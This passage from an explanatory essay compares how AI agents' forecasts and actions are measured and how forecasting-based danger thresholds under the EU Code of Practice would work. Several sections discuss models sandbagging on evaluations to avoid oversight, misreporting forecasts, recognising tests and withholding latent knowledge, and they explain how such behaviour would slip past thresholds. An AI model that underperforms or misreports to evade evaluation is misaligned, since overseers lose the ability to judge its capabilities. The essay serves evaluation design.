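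This leaves open whether the forecasts in *Qwen-AgentWorld* affected the agent's actions. In the mail server example, the agent wrote that changing the routing table would not be enough, and then changed a different setting. Researchers could test whether the forecast influenced that choice by altering it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plan. They would replace the agent's sentence with one predicting that the routing change would work, then let the agent continue. If it still changed the other setting, the written forecast probably did not determine the action.

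## How can prediction and planning be measured on the same task?

A prediction score and a success rate are hard to compare when they come from different situations. Several benchmarks partly avoid this problem by testing prediction and planning in the same environment.

### Benchmarks that test both

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top. In the planning test, the model was given a starting arrangement and a goal, and had to write a list of moves. In the prediction test, it was given an arrangement and a list of legal moves, and had to describe the resulting arrangement. In a verification test, it had to judge whether a given plan would work and, if not, explain why.

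| Test (600 problems each) | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan that works | 206 | 41 |
| Describe the result of given moves | 191 | 4 |
| Verify a plan | 352 | 72 |

GPT-4's planning and prediction scores are close, but they measure different things. The planning test accepts any plan that reaches the goal, while the prediction test requires every fact in a description to be correct. If a description contained ten facts and a model got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 60% of its descriptions would be completely right. The totals also don't show whether GPT-4 could predict the effects of the plans it got right. Even if both tests used the same 600 arrangements, it could have succeeded at both on anywhere from 0 to 191 of them.

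Planning scores have risen a lot since then. *PlanBench* includes versions of its puzzles with misleading or meaningless names, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used two disguised sets and two ordinary ones. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the problems unaided, and GPT-5-mini about 77%. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth when used with a system built on PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, but did much worse unaided. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) used newly written problems based on a recent planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, while GPT-5 performed about as well as conventional planning programs. These scores are all for writing plans, so they don't show whether prediction has improved as much.

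Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *ACPBench*, which uses only questions. They point out that an agent can reach a goal without planning, and that plans are hard to grade when many would work. The benchmark covers 13 planning domains and has seven kinds of question, including whether an action is possible, what it will change and whether a sequence of actions will reach a goal.

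The questions about change are designed so that a model can't score well by assuming that actions do nothing. The facts come from four groups: those that stay true, stay false, become true or become false. When the groups are equally represented, a model that expects no change gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, the same as guessing.

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 78.4% and OpenAI's o1-preview 87.3%. GPT-4o did worst at judging whole sequences of actions, scoring 52.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The o1 models did clearly better than earlier models on multiple-choice questions but not on yes-or-no questions. Question format can therefore affect whether a newer model appears to predict better.

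### Learning an unfamiliar environment

A model may have read about Blocksworld during training. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built environments whose rules a model has to discover. Under their procedure, called WorldTest, the agent first explores without any reward and can reset the environment whenever it likes. It then faces a test in a modified version of the environment. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and simple games, with three tests for each:

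- In the hidden-frame test, the agent watches a recorded sequence with parts of the grid covered, then picks the correct final contents from six options.
- In the planning test, it must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.
- In the changed-rule test, it acts in the environment until it notices that a rule has changed, then identifies when the change happened.

The table shows each model's percentage score. The random agent had up to 1,000 steps to reach each planning target.

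| Agent | Hidden frames | Planning | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 19.8 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 20.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 |
| Random agent | 16.7 | 39.9 | n/a |

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, has a higher raw score on planning than on prediction, but the order reverses when the scores are adjusted for random performance. The adjustment matters because random actions reach the planning target far more often than random guesses pick the right frame. Measured as a share of the distance from random performance to a perfect score, Opus achieved 33% on hidden frames and 26% on planning. The adjusted comparison is still rough, because the models may have stopped well before 1,000 steps. Opus also attempted each problem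 only once, so its raw lead in planning amounts to five problems out of 43.

The human baseline across all three tests was 90.2%, against 39.9% for Opus, but that isn't a typical person's score. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score among the about 20 people who attempted each problem, so a planning problem counts as solved even if only five of 20 people solved it. Each of the 517 participants took only one kind of test, so the results can't show whether people who predicted well also planned well.

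The researchers also tested a program that had the exact rules of every environment. It did worse than the human baseline on all three tests, including planning, where it searched at most ten steps ahead. Being able to predict the result of every action did not make up for its limited search.

Differences in exploration could make prediction and planning scores correlate even if the agent never uses its predictions to plan. An agent that never triggers a rule while exploring will struggle with both tests. On average, people triggered 92.5% of an environment's rules and Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5%. Models that triggered more of an environment's rules generally scored higher there.

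### Losing track of the current state

An agent may also plan badly because it is wrong about the present. Song and Cai (2026) examined this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, using three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms, finding a way through locked doors, and calling software tools that depend on one another's outputs. After each action, the agent updated a written record of the state, and the researchers compared that record with the true state.

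The agent counts as having lost track once the record's average accuracy over several steps falls below one half. Among failed runs in which the agent both lost track and attempted an impossible action, it lost track first in 71% to 78%, depending on the task and model. Both happened at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. The agent typically lost track two steps before its first impossible action.

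This order suggests, but doesn't establish, that errors about the state cause bad actions. The results leave out runs in which only one of the two events happened. The agent also chose its actions by reading the record, so the design made it likely that errors in the record would spread to the actions. Researchers could test whether the errors cause bad actions by correcting the record partway through a run and checking whether the agent's actions improve.

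Success fell sharply as tasks grew. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size (the number of rooms, containers and objects) of 5, and always failed with 20 or more. In a finer search, success collapsed at a state size of about 14 for Haiku, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models collapse later, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed later than GPT-4o, which is larger and generally stronger.

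At each step, the agent also stated what it expected its chosen action to do. It made these consequence forecasts while choosing, and only for the actions it took, so they can't show whether it would have done better by following forecasts for all the available actions.

### Predicting a whole task from its parts

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its separately measured skills would allow. They define goal-directedness as

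GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of random choices and R_capable is the estimated result if the model fully used its skills. A score of 1 means it made full use of them, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate the task by adding these errors to the true heights, picking the two blocks that look tallest and calculating the height of the resulting tower. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, its goal-directedness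 would be 2/3, because its towers were 2 cm taller than random ones and the simulated towers were 3 cm taller.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating height was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still much shorter than its measuring skill implied.

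A model can be bad at a task but highly goal-directed. In a task that combined choosing an arrangement with building it, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as predicted from their separate skills. If a model did better than predicted, scoring above 1, it would mean the researchers had underestimated its skills. Similarly, if an agent acts better than its forecasts imply, the forecasts underestimate its competence.

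The method assumes that the model knows how to combine the skills, and Everitt and colleagues found little sign in the models' logs that this was a problem. It also assumes that the model tries harder on the small tests than on the whole task. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models released in 2024, and excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. They measured skills and whole-task performance in separate runs, so the results can't show which decisions departed from what the model believed.

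### A paired design

A tester can find out whether an agent's forecasts capture its competence by comparing the action the agent takes in a situation with the forecast-implied choice, the action its forecasts rate highest in that same situation. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Copy the environment at a decision point.** The copy has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as files, hidden variables and other programs that are running. The tester also saves what the agent has seen so far. Some decision points should come from other agents' runs, because an agent may forecast well only in situations it usually reaches.
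2. **Collect forecasts.** In one context, the agent sees the saved history and gives the probability of success for every candidate action, including those it wouldn't take. The tester has to define success and set a deadline.
3. **Let the agent act.** In a new context with the same history and no forecasting questions, the agent chooses an action. The tester repeats this to find out how often it chooses each one.
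4. **Run every action.** The tester restores the copy, performs one action and records whether it succeeds. Each action needs many runs if chance affects the result.
5. **Compare the regrets.** The tester compares the regret of the agent's own choices with the regret of the forecast-implied choice. If several actions tie for the highest forecast, the tester averages their success rates.

When an action is only the first step of a plan, the tester must also decide what happens afterwards. A fixed program can take over, so that the forecast depends only on the action and the environment. Alternatively, the agent can continue by itself, which is closer to real use, but its forecast then depends partly on predicting its own later behaviour. The tester must state in the forecasting question which of these will happen.

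Let V(a) be the success rate of action a, V* the rate for the best action, π(a) how often the agent chooses a, and f the forecast-implied choice. The two regrets are

actual regret = V* − Σ π(a) V(a)

forecast-implied regret = V* − V(f).

Suppose an agent has to repair a failing program. In repeated runs, updating a library works 80% of the time, undoing the last edit works 70% and reinstalling everything works 30%. The agent updates the library in seven runs out of ten and undoes the edit in the other three, so it succeeds 77% of the time and its regret is 3 percentage points. When asked for forecasts, it predicts success rates of 50%, 60% and 65% for the three actions, in the same order. The forecast-implied choice is to reinstall everything, with a regret of 50 percentage points.

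A single decision provides little evidence, so the tester averages over many. The next table shows invented results for two models, D and E. At the average decision point, the best action succeeds 80% of the time and a random action 50%. The last column is calculated with the goal-directedness formula, using the best action in place of the model's estimated capability.

| Model | Choice | Success | Regret | Share of possible gain over random |
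|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Its own | 74% | 6 points | 80% |
| D | Forecast-implied | 55% | 25 points | 17% |
| E | Its own | 55% | 25 points | 17% |
| E | Forecast-implied | 74% | 6 points | 80% |

A test based on Model D's forecasts would suggest that it is only slightly better than chance, although its own choices are nearly as good as possible. Model E's forecasts contain information that it doesn't use when it chooses actions. A short program that prompted E for forecasts and carried out the highest-rated action would raise its success from 55% to 74% without any training. The same program would make D perform much worse.

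Riemer and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison using rock, paper, scissors, and Llama 2 70B's results resembled Model E's. The paired design extends the comparison to situations where each action has its own uncertain consequences. The sufficiency test can show that a model's choices contain information missing from its stated beliefs, while the paired design measures how much following the forecasts would change success.

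Chance can inflate both regrets. If ten actions all succeed 70% of the time and the tester runs each one 100 times, the highest observed success rate will average about 77%. Every choice will then seem to have a regret of about 7 points, even though all ten are equally good. Subtracting one regret from the other removes this error because V* cancels, so the difference is more reliable than either regret alone.

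A model can get every probability badly wrong and still have no forecast-implied regret, as forecaster A did in the first section, so the tester should also report Brier scores. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a model's choices are better than the ones its forecasts imply on half of the decisions and worse by the same amount on the rest, the average difference is zero.

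### How the comparison can mislead

**Asking for a forecast may change the action.** GPT-4 coordinated better in the Battle of the Sexes when it had to predict first. Having the model forecast and act in separate contexts prevents this, but it may then reason differently each time. Averaging several forecasts removes some of this variation, but gives the forecasts an unfair advantage if they are compared with single choices. The tester should compare one set of forecasts with one choice, then repeat the whole procedure. The tester can also have the model forecast and then act in the same context, to see how much the question changes its behaviour.

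**The list of candidates may give away good moves.** Thinking of a good action is often the hardest part of planning. If the forecasting context lists an action the agent would never have thought of, the forecast-implied choice may be better than anything the agent could do alone. In a grid with four possible moves, the tester can list them all in both contexts. With free text or computer commands, the tester can collect candidates from several agents and run the action context both with and without the list. Any improvement from adding the list shows how much of the agent's regret came from overlooking good actions. A list of only the agent's own suggestions would leave out the good actions it missed.

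**Written reasoning may help only one of the two measurements.** An agent that reasons for several pages before acting but must give its forecasts as bare numbers could look like Model D because it had less opportunity to reason about the forecasts. Equal limits on reasoning help, but forecasting the results of ten actions may still need more reasoning than choosing one. A model that forecasts all the actions together can also choose an action first and then give it the highest number. Its choice and its forecasts would then agree even if it had not estimated each action's consequences separately. Asking about each action in a separate context would reveal this, but the model might then use the probability scale less consistently.

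**The question may be badly posed.** Psychologists have concluded that subjects lacked knowledge when the questions were too insensitive to detect it, and the same can happen with models. On 24 of the AutumnBench tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet's average score ranged from 6% to 26% across four versions of the prompt, although results from so few tasks are noisy. A model that gives poor probabilities may still rank the actions correctly or describe the next state accurately. If Model D's forecast-implied choices improve when the tester asks for a ranking, the original question failed to measure some of its knowledge.

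**The agent may have another goal.** The design measures regret against the goal the tester sets. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to answer briefly or finish quickly, which can conflict with doing a task precisely. Such a model might look like Model E because it avoids slow actions that it correctly expects to succeed. A model may also perform badly on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that does this only when it recognises a forecasting test will look like Model D.

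**Some actions can't be replayed.** A tester can restore a simulated computer to an earlier state, but can't undo a customer's reading of an email or a market's reaction to a trade. In a simulation, the tester has to decide how the customer or market responds, and the measured regret is only as accurate as that simulated response.

When the actions are harmless, a tester can compare the two choices in the real world without replaying anything. At each decision point, the tester would pick at random either the agent's choice or the forecast-implied one, carry it out, and compare the success rates over many decisions. This estimates the difference between the two regrets but not the regrets themselves, because nobody learns how well the best action would have done. It also takes many more decisions than replaying does, since each one tests a single action. For an action that could cause serious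 and permanent harm, the tester can use only a simulation.

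## What would a danger threshold on forecasting skill catch and miss?

A danger threshold is a level on a capability test at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. European rules list forecasting as something to consider when assessing an AI model, but they don't set a threshold for it.

The wording comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list 14 capabilities as potential sources of serious risk. The seventh is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". This item groups planning and forecasting together, and it is unclear whether "long-horizon" describes both or only the planning.

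A company that signs the code must consider this capability when it identifies a model's risks. The code requires thresholds for risks, not for each capability on the list. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The thresholds must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, so a company could, for example, use a forecasting score in its threshold for loss of control, but it doesn't have to.

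The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Many companies also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives examples of the thresholds in these policies, which concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. None of the examples concerns forecasting.

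*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, does mention forecasting. It lists long-horizon planning and political strategy as separate dangerous capabilities, and suggests that a model skilled at political strategy might score highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Shevlane has since co-founded Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts.

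### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

In 2026, some AI systems would probably have reached a threshold set at the level of the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the best AI system's Brier score on the market questions at about 0.059, compared with about 0.039 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.

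By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Across both kinds of question combined, the difference between the system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time.

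Forecasters also receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it, so a program that just repeated the price would have outscored most of them.

Results from Metaculus, the forecasting website, also suggest near-parity between AI and human forecasters. In the summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In September, an AI system won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup covers only four months, and its human entrants may not be the world's best.

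The developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Systems like this are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that language models without such a program are about six months behind. A test of the model alone would therefore underestimate what its users can build with it.

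Most of these questions are about events the forecaster can't influence. There is less evidence on consequence forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

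*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests such forecasts by running a simulated world with and without a change, such as an extra 500 gold. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much worse when asked to forecast under a real change. Similar wording with no real change had almost no effect on its score. The model therefore seems to have struggled with the effects of the change rather than the wording, though the changed world may also have been harder to predict.

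### Which systems would a threshold catch?

A threshold on general forecasting skill would catch many useful systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes customers who use AI forecasts to trade and to monitor regulatory changes, as well as possible uses in insurance and in deciding which medical treatments to fund. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Rules meant for dangerous systems could make this service slower and more expensive, even if the system can only answer questions.

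General forecasts could also be dangerous in themselves, for instance by helping a hostile government plan. That would be a reason to control access to the forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the system is a competent agent.

A narrower threshold would cover only forecasts of the consequences of actions. To test for cyberattack risk, for example, evaluators could have the system estimate how likely each available action is to succeed in a simulated network. A system that is good only at predicting elections would not meet this threshold.

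The narrower threshold could still catch useful systems if it covered every kind of action. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models on 1,459 questions about effects measured in 36 economics papers. A government choosing between policies would want good answers to questions like these. The threshold therefore has to specify which actions and outcomes matter, such as those in a simulated cyberattack.

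### A simple program can act on good forecasts

A model that forecasts well but acts badly can still be dangerous, because someone can write a short program that queries the model for each action's chance of success and takes the action with the highest forecast. The agents that used an exact simulator badly had to decide when to consult it and how to use the results. Here, the programmer makes both decisions in advance.

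Suppose there are 20 possible actions, with success chances of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and so on up to 0.43. An agent that chooses at random succeeds 24% of the time on average. If every forecast is within 0.03 of the truth, the program's regret is at most 0.06, twice the largest possible error, so it succeeds at least 37% of the time. If the errors are uniformly random between −0.03 and 0.03, it succeeds about 42% of the time on average. At FutureSearch's prices, the 20 forecasts might cost less than $100.

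The guarantee no longer holds when the forecasts are less accurate. With errors of up to 0.10, the program's success rate could be as low as 23%, slightly below the average for random choices, though it would usually be higher.

A Brier score is a poor test of whether forecasts are good enough for such a program. The table compares four forecasters on the same 20 actions, assuming a tester tries each action equally often.

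| Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Success of the program's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.169 | 43% |
| Each within 0.03 of the truth | at most 0.170 | at least 37% |
| 0.24 for every action | 0.182 | 24% |
| The true probabilities plus 0.30 | 0.259 | 43% |

Giving every action the average probability makes the forecasts useless for choosing an action, but it raises the Brier score by only 0.013. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured a gap of 0.017 between superforecasters and the best models of late 2025, which it equated with about a year of progress. The last forecaster, like forecaster A in the first section, has a poor Brier score but ranks the actions correctly. To catch this danger, regulators would have to set the threshold on how often the highest-rated action succeeds, not on the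 Brier score.

Good predictions about familiar actions do not guarantee good decisions either. *ActTime* (2026) studied models that predict how a series of measurements will respond to actions. It found that accuracy on the actions people had taken did not reliably carry over to alternative actions, and that accuracy on the alternatives did not reliably lead to good decisions.

### When the program would fail

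A person, another program or the model itself also has to come up with the 20 actions. If the list leaves out an action with an 80% chance of success, the program can't find it, however good the forecasts are. Shevlane told The Straits Times that the most advanced forecasting systems can already write their own questions about the future, so the model may be able to supply part of the list.

As in the paired design, the source of the list affects the result. If the list contains only the model's own ideas, the test will understate the danger from people who have better ideas.

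Long tasks are harder for the program. A task with five stages and 20 possible actions at each has 3.2 million plans, which is too many to ask about individually. The program can choose one stage at a time, but it will then miss actions that look poor now but make later stages easier.

Suppose each stage has the same success chances as the 20 actions above, and all five stages must succeed. With forecasts within 0.03 of the truth, the program completes the task at least 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.08% for random choices. At that minimum, it succeeds almost nine times as often but still nearly always fails. If it can start again after each failure, however, 100 independent attempts at this rate give it about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 8% for random choices.

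Opponents who adapt can also remove much of the program's advantage. A program that always takes the highest-rated action is predictable, so a defender with the same model can get the same forecasts and block the most promising actions first. Picking actions at random may work better against such a defender.

The forecasts may also become wrong once the defender responds to them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when a forecast influences the event it describes, there may be no correct forecast. It suggests forecasting the outcome under each possible condition. The program could forecast how each action would do against each response, but it would still have to predict which response the defender will choose.

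The program is therefore most dangerous when the task is short, the good options are already known and nobody is working against it. Being able to retry easily makes it more dangerous even on longer tasks.

### A strong agent can score badly

A forecasting threshold would miss a model that acts well but forecasts badly, even though such a model is dangerous without any additional program. For instance, when Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on reward alone, the models got much better at command-line tasks but hardly any better at predicting the terminal's output. A developer who tested only those predictions would have had little reason to think the models had become more capable.

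The European code could allow a similar mistake. It lets companies do less work on a model they consider at least as safe as one they have already assessed. For example, they may not have to give outside evaluators access to it. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks consisted of forecasting questions, a model that had improved only at acting could meet this condition.

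The code also requires no known differences in capability that would materially increase the risk. A developer could not ignore a new skill it had seen the model use, but if it had tested only the model's forecasts, it might not know about the skill.

### When a model doesn't report what it knows

A model's stated forecasts may omit good information it has about consequences. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after different actions, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted video looks best. A thief might take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. The system's internal activity could contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video looks fine.

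The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People have to supply the correct answers, which they can do only in cases they understand. The system could learn to answer from the information it has, or to report what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods would give the same answers in training and differ only in cases where the person is wrong.

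Forecasting tests have the same weakness if testers can't see the real outcome. If they grade forecasts against camera footage, they reward the system for predicting the footage, and a good score doesn't show that the system will report hidden damage. Testers can reduce this problem by using a simulation, where they can check where the diamond is.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. The European code calls this sandbagging and requires companies to use methods that minimise the risk of it. A high score on a sound forecasting or action test is good evidence of ability, but a low score may reflect either a lack of ability or sandbagging.

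A model may be able to misreport a forecast more easily than it can deliberately fail an action test, because a forecast is a single number, while testers can examine the steps that led to a failed action. The paired design would reveal a model that misreported only its forecasts, but not one that deliberately did badly at both.

### Do forecasts become more reliable in capable models?

Supporters of a forecasting threshold could reply that it only needs to work for the most capable models, since those are the most dangerous. Smolin and Wilder's results support this reply, because the more capable models' stated probabilities were a better guide to their decisions. If this trend continues, forecasting tests may become more informative as models become more dangerous.

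This argument is reasonable for one-step decisions like the ones they studied. It is weaker for long tasks, since strong models still forecast their own behaviour and success poorly in the experiments by Blandfort and Pawar and by Kaddour and colleagues. A capable model may also be better at recognising a test and misreporting what it expects.

Agreement between a model's beliefs and decisions is also not enough for a threshold. A model can act consistently on its forecasts and still think of better actions than a tester would list. It can also know how to carry out a multi-step plan, which questions about single actions would not measure.

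If forecasts and actions did match closely on dangerous tasks, a forecasting test would add little to a good action test. Its main advantage would be taking fewer resources to run. Developers would still need action tests to establish the match, and would have to repeat them for new models, because training can change a model's forecasts without changing its actions, or the reverse.

### Four ways to set the threshold

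A regulator could require safeguards when a system passes a forecasting test, when it passes an action test, when it passes either, or only when it passes both. If the tests themselves made no errors, the four rules would apply as follows:

| System | Forecasting test | Action test | Either test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and acts well | safeguards | safeguards | safeguards | safeguards |
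| Forecasts well, acts badly | safeguards | none | safeguards | none |
| Forecasts badly, acts well | none | safeguards | safeguards | none |
| Forecasts and acts badly | none | none | none | none |

A threshold that requires both forecasting skill and planning competence is a poor rule for severe risks, because it misses strong agents that forecast badly and good forecasters that someone could connect to a simple program. A threshold that requires either one catches both kinds of system, but if the forecasting test covers world events, it also catches systems that only answer harmless questions.

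Test errors widen the difference between these two rules. Suppose each test misses 20% of the systems that are good at both skills and wrongly passes 10% of those that are bad at both. If the errors are independent, restricting systems that pass either test misses 4% of the good systems and wrongly restricts 19% of the bad ones. Restricting only systems that pass both tests misses 36% and wrongly restricts 1%.

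The errors may not be independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other. If 10% of the capable systems deliberately failed both tests, and the figures above held for the rest, the "either" rule would miss about 14% of capable systems instead of 4%. A second test therefore protects much less against deliberate failure than against chance errors.

A better version of the "either" rule is to run the action test in two ways, once with the model acting by itself and once with a program that gets forecasts from the model and takes the highest-rated action. The regulator would require safeguards if either version succeeded often enough at the dangerous task. Model D, one of the two invented models in the previous section, would reach a 70% threshold by acting alone, and model E would reach it with the program's help. A system that predicts elections well would not reach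 it unless its forecasts also helped with the task.

The European code already supports this approach. It requires companies to test models with software and tools like those they expect users to have, and to match the skill of people likely to misuse the model. A program that asks for forecasts and picks the highest is easy to build, so it is reasonable to include one in the tests. But this requires a realistic environment for the task, and forecasting tests were supposed to avoid that expense.

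A forecasting test can still be useful as an early warning. The code tells companies to run quicker, less thorough tests throughout a model's development and to assess the model more fully when the results warrant it. A high score on questions about dangerous actions would be a good reason to start the full action tests early, but a low score would not justify skipping them.
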